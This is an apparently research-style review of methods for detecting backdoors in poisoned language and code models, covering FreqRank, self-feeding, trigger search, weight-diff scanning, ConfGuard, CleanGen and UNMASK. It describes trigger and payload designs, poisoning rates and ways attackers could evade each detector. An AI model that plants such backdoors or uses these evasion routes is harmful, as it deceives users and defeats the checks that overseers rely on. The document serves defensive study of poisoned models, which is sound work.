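At p = 0.8, roughly the published rate for writing Java from a description, the formula gives 0.896, so FreqRank should have had nothing to match on about ten of the 100 inputs, but it missed none. p would have to be about 0.95 for even a 50% chance of no such failure in 100 inputs. Among the published insertion rates, only those for translation are near or above that. So the test probably used a translation model, or the selection left out inputs on which the backdoor was unreliable, or both. Neither choice would be improper, but the 100% should not be read as the score for an average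 triggered input.

It is also unclear what counted as a hit. Borana and colleagues "check for the presence of the malicious sub-string" in the output, which could mean that a ranked string had to equal the payload or only that it had to contain it. The difference could matter a great deal for translation and repair, where the output follows the input almost statement by statement. Ten mutants of one function would yield ten translations of largely the same function, with the payload in the same place, so the payload and the code next to it would often form one long shared string. If such a string counted as a hit, the payload would rank near the top almost automatically, and a score of 88 would be unremarkable. If only the payload by itself counted, the same score would be impressive, because long stretches of harmless code would also appear in all ten outputs and make the task harder than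 usual.

The evaluators had to know the payload in advance to score the ranking, but a real user would have to recognise it among up to five suggestions. The array code looks out of place in most functions, and a programmer who read it closely would see the error. The study did not test whether people read it that closely.

### What the test left out

The paper reports a score for FreqRank on the outside model, but the team ran the two baselines, LengthSort and the adapted RAP, only on its own nine models. Without a LengthSort score on the outside model, we can't tell how much of FreqRank's 88% comes from counting how many outputs share a string.

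The experiment also had no clean control. The researchers could have run FreqRank on an unpoisoned PLBART or CodeT5, or on the same 100 inputs without the trigger, to see which string it ranks first when there is nothing malicious to find. Neither paper gives the model's false activation rate.

The team also did not report whether FreqRank could recover this model's trigger. This would probably depend on which trigger the inputs contained, even though the model and payload are the same in each case. The dead-code statement for Java has 53 characters and would be easy to match across several inputs that shared it. The word "cl" has only two, so it would almost never be among the ten longest strings, which are the only ones kept.

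### Could the length of the payload explain the score?

The outside payload, an array snippet, is 56 characters long, more than four times the length of the one in the team's own code-writing models. FreqRank favors longer strings when it cuts the list to ten and again when it breaks ties. A harmless line such as `if b == 0: return None` can therefore beat `benign = 1/0` in a tie. To beat the array snippet, a harmless string must be longer than 56 characters and identical across outputs.

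The scores do rise with length.

| Payload | Characters | LengthSort: payload first (%) | FreqRank: payload first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `benign = 1/0` (average of six models) | 12 | 18.7 | 65.8 |
| "This is a benign summary" (average of three models) | 24 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| Array snippet (outside model) | 56 | Not reported | 88 |

The extra models the team trained with two triggers fit the same pattern. In the two code-writing tasks, FreqRank ranked the payload first for 54% to 71% of inputs. In summarising, it did so for 77% with one trigger and 89% with the other. FreqRank could therefore score as high on a model the team had poisoned itself, with a payload of only 24 characters, as it did on the outside model.

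The three-mutant result also suggests that the long payload helped. Ties are most common with so few outputs, so a long payload should have its greatest advantage there. The outside model's lead in the top five is 19 percentage points with three mutants, but less than two with ten, because the team's own models already reach 98.3%. But reliable inputs would also produce a similar gap, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

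Length may not explain the whole difference, because each length in the table comes with a different kind of output. The summarising models write a sentence or two of English, which probably leaves fewer long harmless strings that could outrank the payload. This may account for much of the jump in LengthSort's score from 18.7% to 62.0%. Something else must matter too, because the six models with the 12-character payload range from 59% to 73%. A longer payload is also harder to match exactly, since a model has more chances to alter a space or a name in 56 characters than in 12. If a hit required the whole string, the outside model must have copied it perfectly in at least two outputs for every input.

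Even so, length probably explains much of why the outside model scored higher than the average of the team's own models. The team could easily check this by running LengthSort on the outputs it had already collected. A score close to 88% would mean that counting added almost nothing for this payload, while a score close to 20% would largely rule out the length explanation.

This makes 88% a poor forecast for the next third-party model a defender checks. An attacker can choose a short payload as easily as a long one, and the test gives no evidence that a 12-character payload would be easier to find in PLBART than in CodeLlama. For a short payload, the 65.8% from the team's own code-writing models is a more cautious guess.

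### How precise is 88 out of 100?

If the 100 inputs are a random sample, their score differs somewhat from the score that a very large number of inputs would give. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p̂ among n inputs, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.88 and n = 100, the interval runs from 80% to 93%. For the 100 hits out of 100 in the top five, it starts at 96%.

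Chance alone therefore does not explain the difference from the team's own average of 69.1%, which was measured on 900 inputs. But it could explain the difference from their best model in the main experiment, Gemini for summarising, which scored 81% on 100 inputs.

The interval applies only to more inputs of the same kind, on the same model, with the same trigger and payload. It doesn't show how well the method would work on another attacker's model. Using 10,000 inputs would have shrunk the margin to less than one percentage point without reducing the uncertainty about other pipelines. Estimating that uncertainty requires several independent pipelines, and the researchers tested only one.

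The team's own results suggest that the variation could be considerable. Its nine models share a trigger and come from the same laboratory, yet FreqRank's first-place score ranges from 59% to 81%. Different attackers' pipelines would also differ in the trigger, the wording of the payload and the strength of the training. Changing the training strength alone defeated one of the detectors that Yan and colleagues tested in 2024. That detector relied on the model's weights. FreqRank should be less sensitive to such changes, but it would still perform worse if gentler training made the payload appear less often.

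### What the authors claim

Borana and colleagues claim little more than they tested. They conclude that FreqRank can localise malicious output from a third-party model "poisoned through a different process", which is accurate for this model. In their limitations section, they name other tasks and other ways of poisoning as the main threat to the generality of their results, and offer the outside model as one piece of evidence that the results do generalise. They also warn that the method may not suit backdoors that insert no string, such as one that deletes a line.

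The claim is too strong only if a reader takes "a third-party model" to mean third-party models in general. The test supports the narrower expectation that FreqRank should work on another team's backdoor if the defender has inputs that reliably trigger it and the payload is a long string with fixed wording. There is no sign that the method was tuned to the outside model, and the team tested on it without strictly having to.

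The test could also be repeated on models from *TrojanedCM* (2023), a public repository of poisoned code models that includes versions of PLBART and CodeT5. Its makers poisoned the models while fine-tuning them for two classification tasks and for generating code from text. The classifiers are unsuitable because they return only a label. The text-to-code models would be useful to compare with the model from Li and colleagues, since the base models are the same but the poisoner and the training stage are different. The repository also includes a framework for poisoning further models, which a researcher could use to vary the length of the payload while keeping everything else the same.

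## What if the trigger is unknown?

Someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a trigger, let alone what the trigger is. FreqRank can find a payload only if it appears in the outputs, and the defender needs the trigger to make it appear. But FreqRank can look for the trigger only after someone has recognised the payload.

Not knowing the trigger matters less once a model is in use. If an attacker hides the trigger in a shared code file, the victim receives a triggered input and can run FreqRank on it. Before adopting the model, though, a defender has only ordinary inputs, and can either wait for the backdoor to misfire or search for an input that activates it.

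### Waiting for a misfire

Backdoors sometimes activate without their trigger. For the nine models that Borana and colleagues poisoned, the false activation rate ranged from 0.1% to 9.2%, with an average of 4.1%. Suppose that a defender collects ten outputs for a trigger-free request, and that each contains the payload with probability q, independently of the others. FreqRank needs at least two copies of a string, and the chance of getting them is

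1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ − 10q(1 − q)⁹.

| False activation rate | Where it occurred | Batches of ten with at least two copies | Average number of outputs before one such batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | CodeGemma, summarising | 23% | 43 |
| 4.1% | Average of the nine models | 6% | 165 |
| 2.0% | CodeLlama, completion | 1.6% | 620 |
| 0.1% | Gemini, generation and summarising | 1 in 22,000 | 220,000 |

220,000 outputs from Gemini would take about seven weeks at 19 seconds each. Even then, FreqRank might not rank the payload highly, because with only two copies it would fall below any harmless string that appears in three outputs and is among the ten longest.

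Comparing outputs only within batches of ten fails to match copies of the payload that appear in different batches. If the payload appeared in 0.1% of outputs, a defender who pooled them all would need about 1,700 for an even chance of having two copies, which would take Gemini nine hours. But a pool that large would also contain so many long, recurring harmless strings that a 12-character payload would almost certainly fall below FreqRank's cutoff, so pooling would require a different ranking.

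The independence assumption is also doubtful. The ten mutants share one request, so if one accidentally sets off the backdoor, the others may too. In the extreme case, 0.1% of requests always misfire and the others never do. One batch in 1,000 would then contain ten copies of the payload. At a misfire rate of 4.1%, the same extreme would give 4.1% of batches instead of 6%, again with ten copies each. Clustering therefore helps the defender most when misfires are rare. Borana and colleagues report only average rates, which don't show how much their models' misfires cluster.

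An attacker can also make accidents less likely by choosing an unusual trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger occurs in the model's own replies and must be rare in ordinary conversation. The trigger is "dormant", chosen after comparing word frequencies in three public collections of chats. A rare trigger doesn't prevent misfires on inputs that lack it, which the 4.1% measures.

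### Feeding a model its own output

A defender might find the trigger sooner by repeatedly using the model's output as its next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested this method, which they call self-feeding, in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They started with an ordinary prompt and continued for up to ten steps, giving the model only the latest text each time. They expected the text to drift from the opening prompt towards the fine-tuning data, which includes the triggers.

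The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were whole requests, such as "show my login credentials" or "delete all files", and the payload was the name of one of eleven attack categories, such as data exfiltration. The twenty starting prompts included "Hello", "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". A program searched each answer for keywords and stopped the chain at the first match. For comparison, they also sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back, and ran both procedures on the base models.

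| Model | Parameters (billions) | Prompts that led to a payload, self-feeding (of 20) | Prompts that led to a payload, repetition (of 20) | False alarms on the clean base model, self-feeding (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 2 of 120 |

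Self-feeding found a backdoor in five of the six models. In the poisoned models, 19.2% of starting prompts led to a payload (the recall). Of the method's 25 detections, 23 came from poisoned models, a precision of 92.0%.

Repetition worked for only one prompt on one model. Mistral produced the payload all ten times when the prompt was "I lost my credentials can you help", and never for the other nineteen prompts. Hasan and Hossain describe all twenty prompts as unrelated to the triggers, but this one is close in meaning to the trigger "show my login credentials".

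A defender needs only one successful chain, which makes low recall per prompt less serious. If each chain succeeds independently with probability r, twenty chains find the backdoor with probability 1 − (1 − r)²⁰. Llama and Phi had one hit each, so r is about 5% and the probability is 64%, which means another set of twenty prompts could easily have missed the backdoor in either model.

Stopping after four steps would still have found all five models, with at most 80 queries per model instead of 200. Recall would have fallen to 10.8%, and precision would have risen to 100%, because both false alarms came at steps six and seven. Hasan and Hossain recommend this shorter version, but they chose the cutoff after seeing the results. Without the prompt about lost credentials, which produced Granite's only hit within four steps, the shorter version would have found only four models.

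### What the self-feeding result depends on

The method worked largely because Hasan and Hossain poisoned the models with a training set that was 80% backdoor examples (1,600 of 2,000). They estimate that the share is 1% to 3% in realistic attacks.

They traced the effect in their chains. Self-feeding puts the model's text where a user's message would go, so the model tends to continue with something a user might write. In these models' training data, four out of five user messages were triggers. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?" and settled into replies such as "cool! what specific help do you need?". At step eight the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and at step nine it responded with the payload. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the user messages a model imitates would nearly always be harmless.

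Some evidence suggests that a trigger can surface without dominating the data. Data exfiltration made up 1,435 of the backdoor examples and accounted for 15 of the 23 hits. The other eight came from categories with 16 to 22 examples each, around 1% of the training data. But these triggers resemble the dominant ones, because they are also requests for private data or for damage to a system. A chain that has drifted towards credentials is already close to them. It would be much less likely to produce a meaningless string such as "###peramaull".

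The keyword check also works only if the defender knows what the payload looks like, and a label such as "data exfiltration" is much easier to recognise than a subtle bug. Both false alarms came from harmless uses of the word "surveillance". The clean Llama model had mentioned surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition, and surveillance systems in a science-fiction story. The poisoned Llama model's only hit was also in the surveillance category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?". Hasan and Hossain don't quote that output, so it could be another false alarm. If it is, self-feeding found four models instead of five.

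The 92.0% precision also reflects a test in which half the models were poisoned. When results are counted by model, the ten-step version wrongly flagged one of six clean models. If that rate held elsewhere and one model in a hundred were poisoned, about 95% of the flagged models would be clean. Six models are too few to estimate the rate well, and all six were base models with no fine-tuning. A clean model fine-tuned on similar casual conversations would have been a better control, since fine-tuning alone could change how a chain drifts.

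### Trying candidate triggers one by one

A defender can also insert many possible triggers and see which one produces harmful behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test this approach and several others. They started from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, poisoned 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data (usually 10%), and used five forms of trigger. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or write negatively about one public figure.

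| Type of trigger | What activates the backdoor | What a search has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" in the prompt | The vocabulary |
| Several tokens | "the year is 2027" | Combinations of tokens |
| Semantic | Expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" | Names and topics |
| Paraphrase | A request written in Gen-Z slang | Writing styles |
| Entity | Any discussion of the chosen public figure | Possible targets |

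The study's token look-up inserts each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranks these candidates by attack success rate. The study assumes the defender has the weights, but the look-up uses only the model's outputs, so someone with text-only access could also run it.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Each setting combined a model, an aim and a trigger type. In the clearest cases, the trigger made a model label 83% to 100% of harmful prompts as safe, while no candidate stood out this way on an unpoisoned counterpart.

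These results measure how well the look-up recognises a trigger that the researchers had already put on the list. The researchers also inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Vocabularies can also be much larger than 24,000 tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives 151,665 for a small Qwen model, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 16% of the time.

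Testing even the smaller list of 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million outputs. Generating them one at a time would take 500 days at the 12 seconds per output that Borana and colleagues measured for CodeLlama. Hughes and colleagues ran models on fast hardware and often needed only short answers, but they still used a cheaper model to judge negative tone because their preferred judge would have cost too much.

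A defender could avoid most of this work by testing each candidate on five prompts and only the best 500 on all 150. This would take 195,000 outputs, about 5% of the total, and should rarely discard a trigger that works nearly every time. It doesn't help much with longer triggers, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is sometimes enough, so a search for single tokens might still find a fragment that works.

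For semantic triggers, the look-up may not need the exact trigger. One Llama model trained on expressions for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. The look-up can then identify the class of trigger even if it can't tell which member the attacker used. Ordinary users are also more likely to mention a politician than to type a meaningless string, so they can more easily set off a broad trigger by accident. A writing style is harder to test because one can't insert it as a string. In a blog post about the study, Hughes and colleagues say they expect the look-up to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

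### Why the defender must know the harmful behaviour

To rank candidates, the look-up must score the outputs, which requires a definition of bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tell their defender the attacker's aim. In the blog post they argue that this is unavoidable, because every language model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any string that changes behaviour would find too many of these to be useful.

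For a code model, knowing the behaviour could mean knowing that the payload creates a security hole, without knowing its wording. The defender would then need a reliable test for security holes.

FreqRank might reduce this requirement for payloads with fixed wording. For each candidate, the defender could collect ten outputs to different requests and look for a long string that recurs with the candidate but not without it. With 24,000 candidates, this would take 240,000 outputs, one fifteenth as many as the full look-up, plus a set of outputs without candidates. A person would still have to discard the harmless associations. Neither team tested this combination.

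### A string that works may not be the trigger

Gradient-based search is meant to avoid testing every candidate. Hughes and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The search starts with a suffix of five tokens. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. It then tests 256 replacements and keeps the best. The search runs for up to 300 steps and requires access to the model's weights.

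Neither this method nor variants adapted to the attacker's aim recovered the planted trigger, though they often found other strings that produced the same behaviour. The search rewards any string that makes the model comply, so nothing steers it towards the planted trigger over the many others that work. Results were similar in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition on finding triggers. According to Khilar, gradient-based methods there reached a recall of about 0.16, which the organisers compared to sampling sentences at random.

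General jailbreaks also affect the look-up. In one poisoned Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In other settings, jailbreaks pushed the trigger down to rank 23 or 345. *ToxScreen* claims in its abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this is true only if "effective" means that the trigger works clearly better than ordinary tokens.

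Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that so many strings can jailbreak is itself suspicious. This could help a defender who has comparable clean models, but their threat model assumes the defender has no trusted reference model. Without one, it is hard to tell sabotage from poor safety training.

Code models have a similar problem. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that trigger-like strings were common in models trained on clean data, across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. Many come from accidental correlations. If a variable name occurs mostly in code with one label, the model may associate the name with that label. These natural triggers were weaker than planted ones but still changed the models' answers.

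Such a string can do harm whether it was planted or arose naturally, so a user may not care which, but someone who accuses a supplier of tampering needs to know. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers can carry over between models with the same architecture or fine-tuning data, so trying a suspicious string on close relatives of the model could help show whether it was planted. A string that works on only one of the models is more likely to be planted, while one that works on all of them may be natural or may come from a poisoned ancestor they share.

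Access to the weights gives another way to tell the two apart. Hughes and colleagues define B(θ, x) as the strength of the refusal signal inside the model for input x, where θ is the set of weights in its last layers. They then take the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which measures how a small change to the input alters the signal's dependence on those weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the test computes

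ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism and lower σ₁, while a jailbreak usually lowers it less. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in their blog post that a scan of this kind recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient search recovered none. However, the paper's methods section gives the ρ cutoff as 0.70, and a real defender would have to choose a cutoff without knowing which candidates were planted.

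### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method does not require a known behaviour or any output from the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. Some tokens tend to score high after any fine-tuning, and the token rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in several clean fine-tuned models. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

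The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, but Khilar also poisoned all the models. The defender needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, so the method doesn't suit a hosted service or a model whose base was already poisoned.

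An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added the token score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on all eight resulting models, while their backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the weight matrices the method uses, but a different token had the highest overall score. A better way of combining the matrices might recover the trigger, though Khilar has not tested one.

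## Can token probabilities mark the malicious string?

Token probabilities can mark the malicious string if it is long and fixed and the model writes from left to right, but harmless text that the model has memorized produces much the same pattern. A defender who sees these probabilities can look for the payload in a single output while the model is still writing it, whereas FreqRank compares several outputs. ConfGuard looks for a run of tokens that the model gave a probability close to 1. CleanGen, an earlier method, looks for tokens that a second model gives a much lower probability.

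### A run of near-certain tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the probability of the model's most likely token at each step. If the probability is above 0.99, a counter goes up by one. Otherwise, the counter returns to zero. When the counter reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the model and reports a backdoor. The ten tokens also show where the suspicious string begins.

The rule works because training rewards a model for matching its probabilities to what comes next in the data. In ordinary text, several words could often come next, so the model spreads probability among them. The payload in the poisoned examples is fixed, so the same token always comes next, and the best possible prediction gives it a probability close to 1 at every step. The team calls the resulting run of high-probability tokens a "sequence lock".

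How close the model gets to 1 depends on how often it sees the payload. With |D| training examples, E passes through the data and a poisoned share λ, this is

F = |D| × E × λ.

If 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a model trained for three passes sees the payload 3,000 times and each clean example three times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this with earlier work on memorisation, in which a model readily reproduced text that occurred 359 times in its training data.

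The team fine-tuned three models on three datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The five triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. In the main test, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. Each cell below gives the share of payloads caught, then the share of clean answers wrongly flagged, both averaged over the triggers.

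| Model | Social questions (SIQA) | Chat (UltraChat) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

The first figure counts only outputs that contain the whole payload, so it doesn't fall when the backdoor misfires.

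ConfGuard also adds little delay, raising the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and it needs no second model. Many commercial interfaces report the probabilities it uses. But a customer who suspects the provider of planting the backdoor can't be sure those probabilities are accurate, because the provider could alter them.

### Payloads that escape the rule

A payload of fewer than ten tokens can't fill ConfGuard's window by itself. "benign = 1/0", the payload in Borana and colleagues' code-writing models, is probably that short, so ConfGuard would catch it only if the model were also nearly certain of the code next to it. Short payloads were also harder for FreqRank to find. A defender could shorten the window, but this would flag more harmless text.

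An attacker can also poison less data. By the formula above, the payload appeared in training about 10,000 times with SIQA, 4,000 times with UltraChat and 1,950 times with CommonsenseQA. Detection was weakest with CommonsenseQA for all three models. The longer version of the paper, *ConfGuard* (2025), reports that detection on this dataset was poor at low poisoning rates and came close to 100% only at a rate of 15%. On the other two datasets, detection stayed high at the lower rates. The number of repetitions may therefore matter more than the percentage of data poisoned, and a small fine-tuning set makes it easier for an attacker to stay below the number that produces a lock.

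*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) objects that ConfGuard struggles when one trigger has several payloads. This is plausible only if there are many. If 3,000 repetitions are split among five payloads, each still appears 600 times. The payload's first token would be uncertain, but the model could still give every later token a probability near 1. The objection is more plausible with 100 payloads, because each would appear only 30 times. *BackFlush* also considers ConfGuard impractical for large vocabularies, but ConfGuard doesn't search the vocabulary.

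### Harmless text that looks the same

The predictable code that caused problems for BAIT could also set off ConfGuard. A standard licence header appears word for word at the top of many source files, so a code model that has begun one will usually give each remaining token a probability close to 1. The same is true of the basic HTML structure of a web page and of text the user has asked the model to repeat.

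Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked whether ConfGuard wrongly flags examples from the training data, and for most combinations of dataset, payload and trigger it flagged under 7%. But the models had seen each example only two to five times, so the test provides little evidence about text that recurs thousands of times. The researchers did not test licence headers or code boilerplate.

The clean answers to the multiple-choice questions are a small test of how ConfGuard handles boilerplate, because all of them followed the pattern "The answer is" plus the chosen option. A model that assigns high probability to the option may do the same for the whole sentence. On CommonsenseQA, with a rare-word trigger and a web link as the payload, ConfGuard flagged 60% of Qwen's clean answers. The team suspects that Qwen had already been trained on similar questions, which would make it more confident.

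Even the 5.3% false-positive rate for Llama on chat is high for everyday use. If one request in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 98% of the answers that ConfGuard stopped would be harmless. The rate could be higher for full-length answers, because the tests limited outputs to 50 tokens. If every stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5.3% chance of a false flag, a 500-token answer would have a 42% chance of at least one. The true figure may be lower, since answers often open with stock phrases and become less predictable later.

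Stricter settings reduce false flags, but the best settings vary by dataset. In tests, a window of about 14 tokens suited SIQA and UltraChat, but on CommonsenseQA detection began to fall when the window exceeded nine tokens. A defender can measure false flags on clean prompts, but needs a poisoned model to measure missed payloads.

Requiring certainty at every token helps avoid false alarms. The researchers also tried judging the ten probabilities together through perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. Ten tokens at 0.99 have the same joint probability, 0.904, as nine at 1 and one at 0.904, so this version can overlook a single less certain token. On Llama, it wrongly flagged 5.2%, 11.3% and 12.1% of clean answers on the three datasets, compared with 1.7%, 5.3% and 7.8% for the original rule.

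### Comparing with a second model

A reference model offers a way to tell a payload from a licence header. Any model trained on public code should expect the header, but only a model with the same backdoor should expect the payload. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a defence on this comparison two years before ConfGuard's publication at a conference. For each token x_t that the suspect model proposes, they compute

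s_t = P(x_t | earlier text) / P_ref(x_t | earlier text),

where P comes from the suspect model and P_ref from the reference model. If s_t is 20 or more, the program discards the token and lets the reference model choose one instead.

The suspect model writes four tokens ahead, and the reference model then checks all four at once. Suppose the suspect model is poisoned and is about to add `print("pwned!")`, one of the study's payloads, to a Python function. The probabilities in this example are invented.

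| Proposed token | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0.90 | 0.06 | 15 |
| `("` | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| `pwned` | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 9,900 |
| `!")` | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

The program keeps the first two tokens because their ratios are below 20. It discards `pwned` and everything after it, and the reference model supplies another word, perhaps `count`. The suspect model continues from there. The function may contain a pointless print statement, but the payload is gone. In a licence header, a typical token might have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.97, a ratio of 1.03, so the program would keep it.

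The last row shows why the flagged tokens may not cover the whole payload. The reference model predicts each token from the text before it, so after `print("pwned` it gives the closing characters a high probability. CleanGen therefore marks the points where the text departs from the reference model's predictions, and a person would still have to work out where the payload starts and ends.

Because no probability exceeds 1, a ratio of 20 also requires the reference model to give the token a probability of at most 5%. A token above 5% is not replaced, however high its probability under the suspect model. An attacker who changes "<" to "<=" might therefore avoid replacement, since a reference model could easily give both tokens more than 5%.

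### What CleanGen removed

Li, Xu and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Payload | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | `print("pwned!")` | 45% | 0% |
| Sentiment steering | Negative statements about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% |
| AutoPoison | A mention of McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Help with a harmful request | 77% | 3% |
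| Chat Backdoor, two turns | Help with a harmful request | 65% | 2% |

Thresholds of 5, 10 and 50 gave similar results, and scores on a general helpfulness test hardly changed. Several of these payloads have no fixed wording, which would make them hard for FreqRank or ConfGuard to detect.

According to the appendix, another group had released only one of the five models, the two-turn chat model. Li, Xu and colleagues trained the other four themselves, following published recipes, although the main text describes the models as provided by the groups that devised the attacks. CleanGen therefore has one result on a third-party poisoned model in the strict sense, and that result was about as good as the others.

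The four-token look-ahead is a compromise on speed. If each token has a chance q of being replaced, a look-ahead of k tokens multiplies the generation time by roughly

(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ).

The numerator reflects k steps by the suspect model and one by the reference model. The rest of the formula reflects how many tokens survive on average before the first replacement. At the team's measured q of 0.089, the formula gives 2.0 for one token, 1.43 for four and 2.2 for twenty, compared with measured averages of 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93.

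These experiments show that the payload usually disappears, but not that the replaced tokens identify it. CleanGen replaced up to 5% of tokens in clean answers, so a clean answer of 200 tokens could have ten replaced. For code injection, it replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered answers than in clean ones, because the payload is only a small part of the code. Ranking tokens by their ratio would locate the payload better than marking every token with a ratio above 20, though Li, Xu and colleagues did not test this.

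### What if the reference model has a backdoor too?

No one can prove that a reference model is clean, so CleanGen requires only that the same attacker hasn't poisoned both models. A reference model with someone else's backdoor still assigns a low probability to this attacker's payload. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this with three of their backdoored models, using each as the reference for the other two. The attack success rate was 0% in four of the six pairings and 4% and 5% in the other two.

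These tests measured the suspect model's backdoor. The reference model's own payload could in principle enter through the replacement tokens, but the reference model supplies only one token at a time, so the suspect model would have to continue the payload.

If both models have the same backdoor, the ratio stays near 1 and the method fails. This could happen without any extra effort by the attacker. The reference model must use the suspect model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and the team builds the model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. The easiest base to use is often the suspect model's own. If that base already had the backdoor, as with the PLBART and CodeT5 models that Borana and colleagues drew on, the backdoor could survive in both fine-tuned models. A base from an unrelated developer would be safer but may well have a different tokenizer.

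Wang, Zhang and colleagues later tested CleanGen as a detector on their poisoned Llama models, flagging an answer if CleanGen changed its meaning enough. When the payload was the script command, this caught 94% of payloads on SIQA, 71% on UltraChat and 80% on CommonsenseQA, but wrongly flagged 16%, 2% and 54% of clean answers, respectively. When the payload was a web link, it caught only about 16% on UltraChat. The method also took 2.4 times as long as ordinary generation.

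The comparison is somewhat unfair to CleanGen, which is meant to remove payloads. Changing one word of a web address can break the link without much changing the answer's meaning, and this test would count that as a miss. The false flags are a more serious problem. The team attributes them to differences in size and fine-tuning between the two models, which can make their token probabilities differ on harmless answers too.

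### A test on models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models start with an answer made up only of blanks. At each step they predict all the blanks at once and fill in some of them, usually those predicted with the most confidence. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ConfGuard and their own method, UNMASK, on 40 poisoned models of this kind. No one who developed ConfGuard helped poison the models.

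They had to adapt the rule. Their version records each token's probability when the model fills it in, then finds the longest run of neighbouring tokens at 0.99 or above. They set the cutoff using 50 clean prompts, aiming to flag 5% of clean inputs. Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Attack and model | ConfGuard accuracy | UNMASK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
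| BadDLM, eight models | 0.48–0.52 | 0.94–0.97 |
| SHADOWMASK, MMaDA-8B | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| SHADOWMASK, LLaDA-8B | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| SHADOWMASK, LLaDA2.0-mini | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| SHADOWMASK, Dream-7B | 0.72 | 0.97 |

ConfGuard assumes that ordinary text contains points where the model has to choose between several continuations. A model that writes from left to right must make each choice as it reaches that point, but a diffusion model can fill in the words on both sides of a difficult word first, which may make that word nearly certain. Clean answers can then contain long confident runs, and Wang, Lin and colleagues found that these already reached the original cutoff of ten. Neighbouring tokens may also be generated many steps apart, so a run no longer represents a continuous sequence of generation steps.

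The order of writing doesn't explain every failure. Some BadDLM payloads are behaviours, such as answering harmful requests, and have no fixed string to find. When LLaDA was poisoned to answer harmful requests, a triggered answer had a longer confident run than a clean one in only about 15% of comparisons. This is probably because the clean answers were mostly refusals, which tend to follow a stock formula and so look more suspicious by this measure than the free text of the triggered answers.

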